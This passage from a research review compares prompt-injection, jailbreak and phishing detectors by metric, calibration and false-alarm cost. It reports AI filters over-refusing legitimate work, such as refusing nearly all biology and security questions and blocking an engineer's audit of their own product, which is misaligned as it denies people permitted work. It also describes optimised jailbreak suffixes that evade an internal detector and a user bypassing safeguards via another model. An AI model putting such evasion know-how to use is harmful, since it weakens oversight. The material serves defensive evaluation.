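The choice of score can also determine whether a change to a single detector looks like an improvement. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), adding retrieval to a moderation model raised its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks posts, from 0.658 to 0.723 with one way of querying it. The accuracy of its decisions about which posts to flag fell from 62.2% to 50.5%.

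Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, meaning that a detector's scores don't match the true probability of an attack, but they didn't test this. They suggest temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores by one constant. This can't improve recall at 1% FPR when the threshold comes from the ROC curve, because that recall depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried temperature scaling on two prompt-injection detectors. It roughly halved their calibration error but didn't change their false positives at a threshold of 0.5.

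### The test set changes the winner too

The word-frequency detector has the best macro-F1 on hard negatives, 0.81, but only 0.50 on general jailbreaks, about the same as guessing. Akinrele and Gowda think the hard negatives happen to contain wording that separates the two classes well. Adding flags for attack phrases raised the detector's macro-F1 on general jailbreaks to 0.56. On hard negatives, it cut macro-F1 to 0.62 and recall at 1% FPR from 23% to 1%. The flags match the sort of wording that NotInject puts in harmless prompts.

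They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses the ProtectAI v2 detector. On standard injections, its macro-F1 was 0.72, almost the best, and at 5% FPR it caught 33% of attacks, more than either detector in the table. On hard negatives at the same FPR, it caught 1 of 339 attacks. A buyer could therefore use the detection rate at 5% FPR to justify either choosing or rejecting LLM Guard, depending on the test set.

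*Passing the Test You Trained On* found the same problem with 15 released detectors, all ranked by recall at 1% FPR. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA (a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code) and AgentDojo (a benchmark of software agents). It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, another agent benchmark.

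| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, but not on the attacks in this test. Horizon-Labs, which leads both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, none of which overlap with the test attacks. For a buyer, finding a test set that resembles the detector's future input is probably more important than choosing between AUROC and recall at 1% FPR.

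### Reversals that may be noise

Recall at a strict false-alarm budget varies so much that researchers who expect AUROC to mislead can easily find apparent reversals. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also tested two general-purpose models as judges of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Llama 3.1 8B had the higher AUROC, 0.93 to 0.90, while Qwen2.5 7B had slightly higher recall at 1% FPR, 57.4% to 55.3%. But a few harmless outputs with high scores determine Llama's threshold, so the 95% interval for its recall runs from 27% to 75%, and the data are consistent with a large lead for either model.

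A change to Sheltron produced a larger reversal. Telling the detector what the user had asked for raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its recall at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the developers may never have trained it for this. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a similar gap, with recall of 41.6% on one family of jailbreaks despite an average AUROC of 0.962.

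Shire and Kim report a reversal that is hard to reconcile with their other results. Their DeBERTa detector beats their DistilBERT detector on F1 (0.988 to 0.983) and on AUROC. But when they measure the share of the possible area under the ROC curve below 10% FPR, DistilBERT wins, 0.937 to 0.850. They also report that at 1% FPR, DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks and DistilBERT 96.3%. DeBERTa's share of the area should then be at least 0.886, because recall can't fall as the FPR rises. The 0.850 must therefore come from different prompts or an error, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the ranking changes.

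### When the ranking stays the same

If one detector has both higher recall and a lower FPR than another, every score that penalises both kinds of error will rank it higher. This holds for F1 on a given test set, Recall minus FPR, Safetility at any tau, and expected cost with any weights on the two errors. In Litvak's table of each model's best prompt, GPT-5.2 ranks above Claude Haiku 4.5 at any tau because it catches more phishing (93.4% against 90.9%) with a lower FPR (2.0% against 7.1%). Five of the 11 models in that table have both lower recall and a higher FPR than another model, so an operator can discard them before choosing a score.

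The best detector can also stay first under both scores while the order below it changes. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its own moderation model had the best F1 on harmful responses and also caught the most, 93.2%, when each model was held to a 5% FPR. GLM had the second-best F1, 81.3%, but caught only 48.3% at that limit, behind a small model called Shieldstral, which caught 65.7%. Someone who couldn't use the top model would therefore need the ranking at 5% FPR to choose another.

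When one detector has higher recall and the other has a lower FPR, the ranking changes if misses are given enough weight relative to false alarms, but the weight needed can be unrealistically high. With its best prompt, Qwen 3 catches 96.9% of phishing, against 96.7% for Grok, a difference of two emails out of 1,000. But it blocks 43.3% of legitimate mail, against 5.0% for Grok. If 1% of mail is phishing, Qwen is the better choice only if missing one phishing email is worse than blocking about 19,000 legitimate ones.

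## Whether a measured false-positive rate holds in use

Researchers measure a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) on one collection of legitimate items, and the rate can be very different on another. Yet every score that penalises false alarms treats the FPR as known. An operator who chose a detector for its 5% FPR could find that it blocks a quarter of real users' requests.

### Setting a threshold from calibration data

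To set a threshold for an FPR of 5%, an operator usually runs the detector on a set of legitimate examples, called calibration data, and picks the score that 5% of them exceed, known as the 95% quantile. With 200 calibration prompts, ten score above the threshold at an FPR of 5%, and only two at 1%.

If users' prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, about 5% of them will also score above the threshold. The only error is then sampling error, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. If users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration prompts, the false-positive rate could be almost anything, and adding more calibration prompts of the same kind won't help.

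### The Albany study

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues at the University at Albany measured how large this second error can be. Their paper, *Beyond AUROC*, covers four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal state while it processes a prompt:

- **MTK** compares the prompt, at each layer of the model, with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. It flags prompts whose nearest neighbours change from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for harmless ones.
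- **GradSafe** works out how training on the prompt would change the model's weights, and compares that with the changes that known unsafe prompts would cause.
- **HiddenDetect** looks for internal signals associated with refusing a request.
- **A linear probe** is a logistic regression on the model's internal activations, trained on MTK's reference prompts.

For comparison, they added a perplexity filter, which uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability. They ran all five on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of published jailbreaks. These include translating a request into Zulu, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, and adding a suffix that an algorithm has optimised to get past the model's refusals.

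Each threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions. The table shows the resulting FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
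| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that. On WildChat's chatbot logs, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%, though one was only 5.2%.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked two other explanations. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the size of the calibration set isn't the main problem. WildChat's labels were assigned automatically, so some prompts labelled harmless might be jailbreaks, but removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

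MTK and the linear probe have an unfair advantage on Dolly because both use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. This lowers the scores of the calibration prompts, and therefore the threshold. But it can't explain the whole gap, because GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't use Dolly this way and also went far over the false-positive budget.

Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' decision to set a filter's threshold on WildChat. But a bank's chatbot or a coding assistant receives different prompts from those in either chat dataset, so its operator would still need to check the threshold on its own traffic.

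### Recall after recalibration

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the FPR back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught far fewer attacks. The next table shows the results for Llama 3, averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall, 5% threshold from Dolly | Recall, 5% threshold from ToxicChat | Recall, 1% threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 93.3% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
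| GradSafe | 0.947 | 85.6% | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 13.1% | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but misses more than four in five attacks at a 1% FPR. The linear probe has the highest average recall at that FPR of any internal detector on any of the four models, 41.6%, which means it still misses more than half. Much of these detectors' apparent recall with a curated calibration set comes from a threshold that is far too low for real use.

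The averages also hide attacks that get through almost every time. On Llama 3, MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, one of the families that use an optimised suffix, but catches only 0.2% of SAA prompts at 5% FPR. Most harmless prompts score below the SAA prompts, but the top 5% score above nearly all SAA prompts. On Llama 2, raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increases MTK's recall on SAA from 11% to 100%. If an operator's threshold is near such a sharp change, a small difference in the calibration data could make the detector start or stop catching a whole class of attacks.

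SAA's suffix appears to hide the attack from MTK. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of prompts that combined the SAA template with 850 different harmful requests, but 96.9% when the suffix was removed. The simple perplexity filter has a mean AUROC below 0.6 on all four models, yet it caught every SAA prompt on three of them, even with false positives limited to 1%, because the suffixes look like gibberish. The filter does poorly on fluent attacks, so it would be more useful alongside an internal detector than in place of one.

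These results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the attackers used published prompts and didn't adapt them to the detectors. However, a missed jailbreak prompt doesn't always lead to harm. When the team inspected 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful instructions that someone could act on.

The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The Albany team adapted GradSafe for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all four, so the comparison between detectors is less reliable than the comparison between calibration sets.

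### The reference prompts matter too

Some detectors depend on a second set of data. MTK's reference prompts, for example, determine its scores before anyone chooses a threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks or, as a control, with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to 5% FPR after each replacement.

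| Model | SAA recall, ordinary references | SAA recall, SAA-like references | Recall on the other families, ordinary references | Recall on the other families, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new references closed the gap for SAA on Llama 3 and Vicuna but made the detector somewhat worse elsewhere. On Mistral, they made it worse at everything. A vendor who patches a detector after an attack should therefore remeasure its recall on all the old attacks, even when the FPR hasn't changed.

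Results also depend on the random choice of reference prompts. With the test prompts and the rest of the detector held fixed, MTK's recall on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. The researchers add that this variation wasn't consistently larger than the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts. The random seeds in MTK's public release ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth when compared with about 50 alternatives, so its published results are better than a typical run would give.

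### Moving a threshold to another model or attack

Bad calibration doesn't always show up as false alarms. In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested another internal detector on 40 kinds of attack and five open models. They set its thresholds separately for each model, using difficult harmless text such as encoded passages, quotations from untrusted sources and discussions of security. The detector caught 81.1% of attacks of kinds it hadn't seen in training, at an average FPR of 0.70%.

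Guo and colleagues write that their method guarantees a false-positive rate within the nominal budget, but with a budget of 1%, the rate on a DeepSeek model was 1.55%. The guarantee applies only if new harmless text resembles the calibration text, and even then only approximately, because the calibration set is finite.

They also applied thresholds to a model they hadn't calibrated them for. The FPR stayed at 0.69%, but recall fell to 5.0%, although the AUROC was still 0.915. They had also withheld the attack's whole category from training, but that alone had reduced recall by only three points. An operator who checked only for false alarms after switching models would think the detector still worked.

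A fixed threshold can also fail when the attacks change. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three released prompt-injection detectors at a 1% FPR on 399 harmless prompts, then kept them fixed while changing the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors rated the missed attacks as at most 1% likely to be attacks, so lowering the threshold slightly would catch few of them.

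### Legitimate emails with mismatched domains

Litvak's domain-checking prompts benefit because 98.4% of the legitimate emails in PhishNChips have matching domains. Real offices receive many legitimate emails without matching domains, such as a colleague's email with a Google Doc link, a calendar invitation with a Zoom link, or a newsletter that links to someone else's site.

With the plain domain-checking prompt, the 11 models blocked an average of 54.0% of the benchmark's 16 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, compared with 7.4% of those with matching domains. Litvak then generated 100 more such mismatched emails and tested two models on them. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. On the benchmark, their FPRs with the same prompt were 3.8% and 1.1%.

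At those rates, Safetility falls almost to zero. GPT-4o-mini's FPR of 72% is 7.2 times tau. Its score is divided by the fifth power of that ratio, about 19,300, and drops from 87.1% to 0.005%. Grok's score with this prompt drops from 53% to 0.001%.

But no office receives only mismatched emails. The next table shows what would happen with different mixtures of matching and mismatched emails, assuming that each model's benchmark FPR applies to matching emails and that recall stays the same.

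| Share of legitimate mail with mismatched domains | GPT-4o-mini FPR | GPT-4o-mini Safetility | Grok FPR | Grok Safetility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2% | 73% | 5.5% | 51% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 37% | 9.9% | 27% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 5% | 18.7% | 2% |
| 100% | 72% | 0.005% | 89% | 0.001% |

Both models reach Litvak's 10% limit when about a tenth of legitimate mail has mismatched domains. Grok has the lower FPR until that share reaches about 14%, and GPT-4o-mini has the lower FPR above it. An office could estimate its own share from a few hundred recent emails, and it would learn more about these two models from that estimate than from the benchmark FPR.

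The 100 extra emails are synthetic and may be unusually hard. With this prompt, Grok blocked only 11 legitimate emails in the entire benchmark, so it must have accepted at least five of the 16 mismatched ones there, a higher share than the 11 it accepted out of the 100 extra emails. But even if the true false-positive rate for mismatched mail were half of what Litvak measured, Grok would exceed the 10% limit once about a fifth of legitimate mail was mismatched.

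Litvak acknowledges the problem and calls the low FPRs "benchmark-conditional". But the test included only one of the four configurations Litvak recommends (GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt). The other three add an instruction to compare domains, and nobody has published their FPRs on this kind of mail.

### Harmless prompts with attack-like words

Prompt-injection detectors have a similar weakness, because they can do well in testing by learning to flag words that are common in attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) identified three such shortcuts, in which defences react to trigger words, a text's topic, or an instruction's position, whatever the writer intended. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text can look strong while blocking many realistic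 harmless prompts.

NotInject tests for this with 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight content-safety models on it, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows how many prompts in each group each model flagged.

| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three | FPR on all 339 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
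| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.5% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.9% |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Granite Guardian clearly reacts to the trigger words. Qwen3Guard's increase from zero to four could easily be chance. These models mainly detect harmful content such as violence and hate speech, so NotInject is an easier test for them than for a dedicated prompt-injection detector. A detector can also have a low FPR because it flags very little. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms here, but two of its three sizes had an average F1 of only about 0.36 on six other benchmarks.

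A single change to a specialised detector can substantially alter its false-positive rate. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding one detection technique to a rule-based system increased its false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13, or from 0.9% to 3.8%.

A detector's false-positive rate on NotInject isn't an estimate of its rate in use, which could be higher or lower. Most users rarely write prompts full of the trigger words NotInject uses, so the test may overstate the rate. But its prompts are artificial, and its creators warn that it may understate how often detectors block realistic prompts from varied fields.

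Shire and Kim found evidence for that warning. They collected 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public sources and wrote another 600 that imitate the style of attacks. Two people judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on all but one. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the prompts from public sources.

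They then tried every threshold for three kinds of detector. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or fewer of the public prompts. Their usual method of choosing the threshold that maximises F1 on validation data was also unstable. Five training runs of the same DeBERTa detector, differing only in random seed, produced thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904.

Adding harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim wrote themselves, but many remained on the public prompts. A developer who trains a detector on examples like NotInject's and then reports a low FPR on NotInject may have improved the detector's score on that test more than its performance in use. Training on prompts from the same public sources might work better, but Shire and Kim haven't tried it.

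### How many legitimate items a test needs

Even with the right kind of traffic, a small sample can't establish a low FPR. Suppose a detector blocks 7 of 1,000 legitimate emails. In repeated tests with new emails, the number blocked would typically vary by about the square root of 7, or 2.6. Allowing twice that variation in each direction gives a range of roughly 2 to 12. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for rare events, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.4% for the FPR.

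The detector's measured false-positive rate is 0.7%, but the test is too small to establish that the true rate is below a 1% limit. If the detector continued to block 0.7% of legitimate emails, an operator would need to test over 4,000 of them before the whole confidence interval fell below 1%.

If the true FPR is p, a test on n independent items has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding no false alarms. That chance falls below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so a test that finds none rules out only rates higher than that.

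| Legitimate items tested, with no false alarms | Highest FPR still plausible |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 113 | 2.6% |
| 339 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

LLaDA-Guard's perfect result on NotInject is therefore compatible with an FPR of up to 0.9% on prompts of that kind.

The first row comes from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones and reported 97.25% detection with zero false positives. The recall is well supported, but with only 18 legitimate emails, the FPR could be as high as 15%. With τ at 10%, Claude's Safetility could be anywhere from about 10% to 95%.

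The study also can't show that Claude raises fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, which flagged two of the same 18 emails. A difference of two could easily be luck. The suspicion scores are a little more reassuring. With the threshold at 50 out of 100, Claude gave the legitimate emails an average of 15 and every category of phishing an average of at least 76. But an average over 18 emails is a poor guide to how Claude would score an unusual invoice or a badly written request from a new client, the emails most likely to cause a false alarm.

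All these intervals assume the items are independent. A thousand emails from 20 senders contain less information than a thousand that each come from a different sender, because a detector that blocks one issue of a newsletter will usually block the others. The same applies to synthetic emails that one model wrote to fit a few scenarios, as in PhishNChips, where the legitimate emails fall into eight categories.

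An operator can get a much larger and more relevant sample by running the detector on live traffic without letting it block anything. Because harmful items are usually rare, the share of all items flagged is close to the FPR, even if nobody labels them. If a detector flags 300 of 10,000 emails and at most 1% of the emails are phishing, its FPR must be between about 2% and 3%. This method would reveal an FPR of 27% within a day. To distinguish an FPR of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, someone would have to read the flagged emails.

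## What false alarms cost people, and where to set the limit

An operator who has measured a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) still has to decide whether it is low enough. Researchers have used very different limits.

| Detector | Limit on the FPR | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak's email agent | 10% | Blocks an email |
| Jabarian and Imas's tests of AI-text detectors | mainly 0.5% to 5% | May lead to a false accusation |
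| Jacob and colleagues' prompt-injection filters | 0.05% to 1% | Blocks a prompt |
| Cunningham and colleagues' chatbot filter | 0.1% | Refuses a request |

All of these numbers appear to be judgements. None of the four papers reports an experiment that exposed users to different false alarm rates. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters, complain that researchers often don't count how many harmless prompts a filter blocks, let alone measure how users react.

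### Six prompts, none of them good

The six role prompts in PhishNChips show how far ordinary configurations are from any of these limits. The figures are Litvak's averages over 11 models.

| Prompt | What it tells the model | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | Err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | Process the inbox efficiently, separating safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
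| Trust context | Colleagues routinely share documents | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | Avoid blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% |
| Baseline | Decide whether the user should click | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | The boss is busy, so don't over-check | 55% | 26% |

Only "security first", "balanced" and "baseline" show the strict trade-off between security and usability that Litvak describes. Of the other three prompts, "helpful" and "trust context" do worse than "balanced" on both kinds of error, and "efficiency first" does worse than "baseline" on both. Although the "helpful" prompt includes a warning that users find refusals frustrating, the model blocks 13 more legitimate emails per hundred with it than with "baseline".

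A more cautious prompt usually raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate because it gives the model no new information about the email. A request to review a contract can come from a supplier or a criminal, and the text may look the same. Telling the model to be careful lowers its threshold for blocking, so it blocks more of both. Changing the prompt from "balanced" to "security first" catches 23 more of every 100 phishing emails and blocks 27 more of every 100 legitimate ones. If 1% of mail is phishing, that is about 116 extra legitimate emails blocked for each extra phishing email caught.

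During development, Litvak tried a prompt that required strong evidence before blocking, and recall fell to about 50%. Litvak also found that models shown only the links, without the surrounding emails, invented signs of phishing and blocked 33% of the legitimate links.

Nearly all legitimate mail in the benchmark links to the sender's own domain. The domain-checking prompts avoid the trade-off there because they specify which evidence the model should check.

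Prompting for more caution doesn't always raise recall, either. In the side experiment, Gemini 3 Flash caught 98.5% of phishing with a security-minded system prompt and a neutral question, but 85.7% when the question was security-minded too. Litvak doesn't explain the drop.

### From rates to interruptions

An FPR only becomes a burden when someone multiplies it by a volume. The next table assumes a worker who receives 100 legitimate emails a day, a chatbot with a million harmless requests, and a security team whose tools examine 10,000 harmless events per shift, with five minutes to check each alert. (The volumes are invented.)

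| FPR | Emails blocked per worker | Requests refused per million | Alerts per shift | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 57 a day | 570,000 | 5,700 | 475 hours |
| 10% | 10 a day | 100,000 | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| 5% | 5 a day | 50,000 | 500 | 42 hours |
| 1% | 1 a day | 10,000 | 100 | 8 hours |
| 0.38% | 2 a week | 3,800 | 38 | 3 hours |
| 0.05% | 1 a month | 500 | 5 | 25 minutes |

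At 1%, the worker loses an email every day and the false alerts take up one analyst's shift. At Litvak's limit of 10%, the alerts would occupy ten analysts. Much of the disagreement about limits therefore comes from differences in how many items each person handles.

Assistants that search documents before answering need an especially large number of checks, because one question can bring up several passages and each may carry a hidden instruction. Rai (2026) tested filters for these passages in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, the first version of Prompt Guard, caught 90.0% of malicious passages but also flagged 69.0% of harmless ones. If an assistant checked five harmless passages per question, and the errors were independent, the filter would flag at least one passage for 99.7% of questions.

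Rai attributes this to ordinary documents that contain instructions. "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in the middle of a news story. Rai's detector takes both the user's question and the passage as input, and reached 99.4% recall at 2.6% FPR. On 120 pairs that put the same sentence in a harmless and a malicious context, it classified both versions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's detector and 17.5% for a keyword filter.

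This comparison favours Rai's detector, because its training data came from the same synthetic source as the test and the other filters saw only the passage. Even so, if an assistant checked five passages per question, a 2.6% FPR would mean a false alarm on about one question in eight. Dropping the flagged passage and answering from the other four would cause far less trouble than refusing to answer.

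### What deployed systems accept

Email providers seem to aim far below 10%. In a 2015 blog post, *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, Google said that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in Gmail's spam folder. If Google counted the messages that users moved out of spam, the figure leaves out those that nobody missed. The figure is also old, and the filter uses far more than the text of an email. But it is 200 times lower than Litvak's limit, even though the recipient can undo the mistake.

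Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse have moved in the same direction. The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues write that this rate and the computing it required made it less practical to deploy. Anthropic's 2025 announcement says the increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant, though a later Anthropic post says that refusing harmless questions frustrated users. The successor flagged 0.05% of traffic in a background trial that blocked nothing. Those flags include any genuine attacks, so false alarms made up at most 500 requests per million.

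Even with an average this low, a few people may face frequent false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for specialists. A chemist who asked ten GPQA-level questions a day could expect two or three refusals. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, so the problem may shrink as the filters improve.

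Anthropic accepted many more interruptions when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It said the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and conceded that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". The 5% figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

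The flags were concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports results from outside testers. The model handed about 8% of one testing firm's tasks to a weaker model, and about 35% of the tasks in an exam for software agents. Another firm, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These test questions contain much more advanced science than ordinary chats do.

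Anthropic accepted this partly because it feared a catastrophic misuse and partly because, as it wrote in August, waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Fable 5.2 has since blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), and Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, however, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

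### When users give up

Complaints about the filters continued after these changes. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude Code found one problem, which took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several business days, giving up any special data retention terms and submitting an identity document, with no promise of approval.

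The post got more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own, and that a block doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights.

That account comes from one person, who doesn't name the Claude model involved. Still, it shows how blocking legitimate work can drive a user to another model. The switch also removed whatever protection the filter offered, a loss that no score based on recall and FPR would measure.

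Security analysts usually can't switch to another tool, so the worry is that false alarms will make them stop paying attention. Axelsson (2000) assumed this without evidence. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21. Respondents confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, which they had to check by hand.

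But the interviewees attributed most of these to what the paper calls benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to detect, but the behaviour is legitimate. An administrator scanning the company's own network would be an example. The blocked engineer may have been another, since looking for weaknesses in a product is the same activity whoever owns it. Making the classifier better at recognising security work wouldn't help either of them, because it would still lack information about who is doing the work and with what permission.

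Studies of browser warnings come closer than interviews to establishing how many false alarms it takes before people stop responding, because they measure what people did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers over 25 million warnings in two browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, which often have a harmless cause, but only 18% of warnings about phishing. Firefox users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings. People evidently don't ignore all warnings equally, and the gap between the browsers suggests that a warning's design matters as well as its accuracy.

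Neither study varied the false-alarm rate, and neither did Anthropic's experiment with paid testers of Claude Code. We therefore can't use them to decide whether the limit should be 10% or 0.1%.

### Warning, quarantine and second opinions

A false alarm does less damage if the detector does something milder than blocking, such as showing a warning. The worker still gets the email and loses a few seconds. But recall then also depends on whether the worker heeds the warning. If people clicked through 18% of correct warnings, as Chrome users did for phishing, a detector that caught 93% of phishing would stop about 76% of it.

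Quarantine holds a flagged email until someone releases it. Suppose Grok 4.1 Fast, with its best prompt, filters mail for a worker who receives 100 legitimate emails and one phishing email a day. It would quarantine about five legitimate emails for every phishing one. Checking six emails a day is tolerable, but a worker who finds that most of them are harmless may start releasing them all without looking.

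Anthropic's newer filters send suspicious traffic to another classifier. In one two-stage version by Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that needed little computation passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, which made the final decision. The first stage could flag that much traffic without users noticing because a false alarm there only used extra computing time. Together with more efficient models and software, this design reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Sending flagged traffic to a second classifier is probably the best of the milder responses wherever a more accurate classifier exists.

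Fable's fallback to a weaker model also makes a false alarm less harmful. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had flagged, and 56% when those questions counted as failures. These results suggest that users whose requests fall back lose much less than users who get a refusal, at least on questions the weaker model can answer. People who used the model through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. Anthropic also blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

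Even with the fallback, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters that fired on unrelated tasks.

### The "uncertain" verdict

A detector can also give no verdict. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave models the address, code and screenshot of 19,131 phishing websites and 243 legitimate ones, and let them answer "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain".

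| Model | Legitimate sites flagged | Legitimate sites uncertain | Phishing flagged | Phishing uncertain | Phishing cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 22.2% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.2% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen | 1.2% | 30.9% | 65.2% | 29.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama | 6.6% | 0% | 70.1% | 0.2% | 28.7% |

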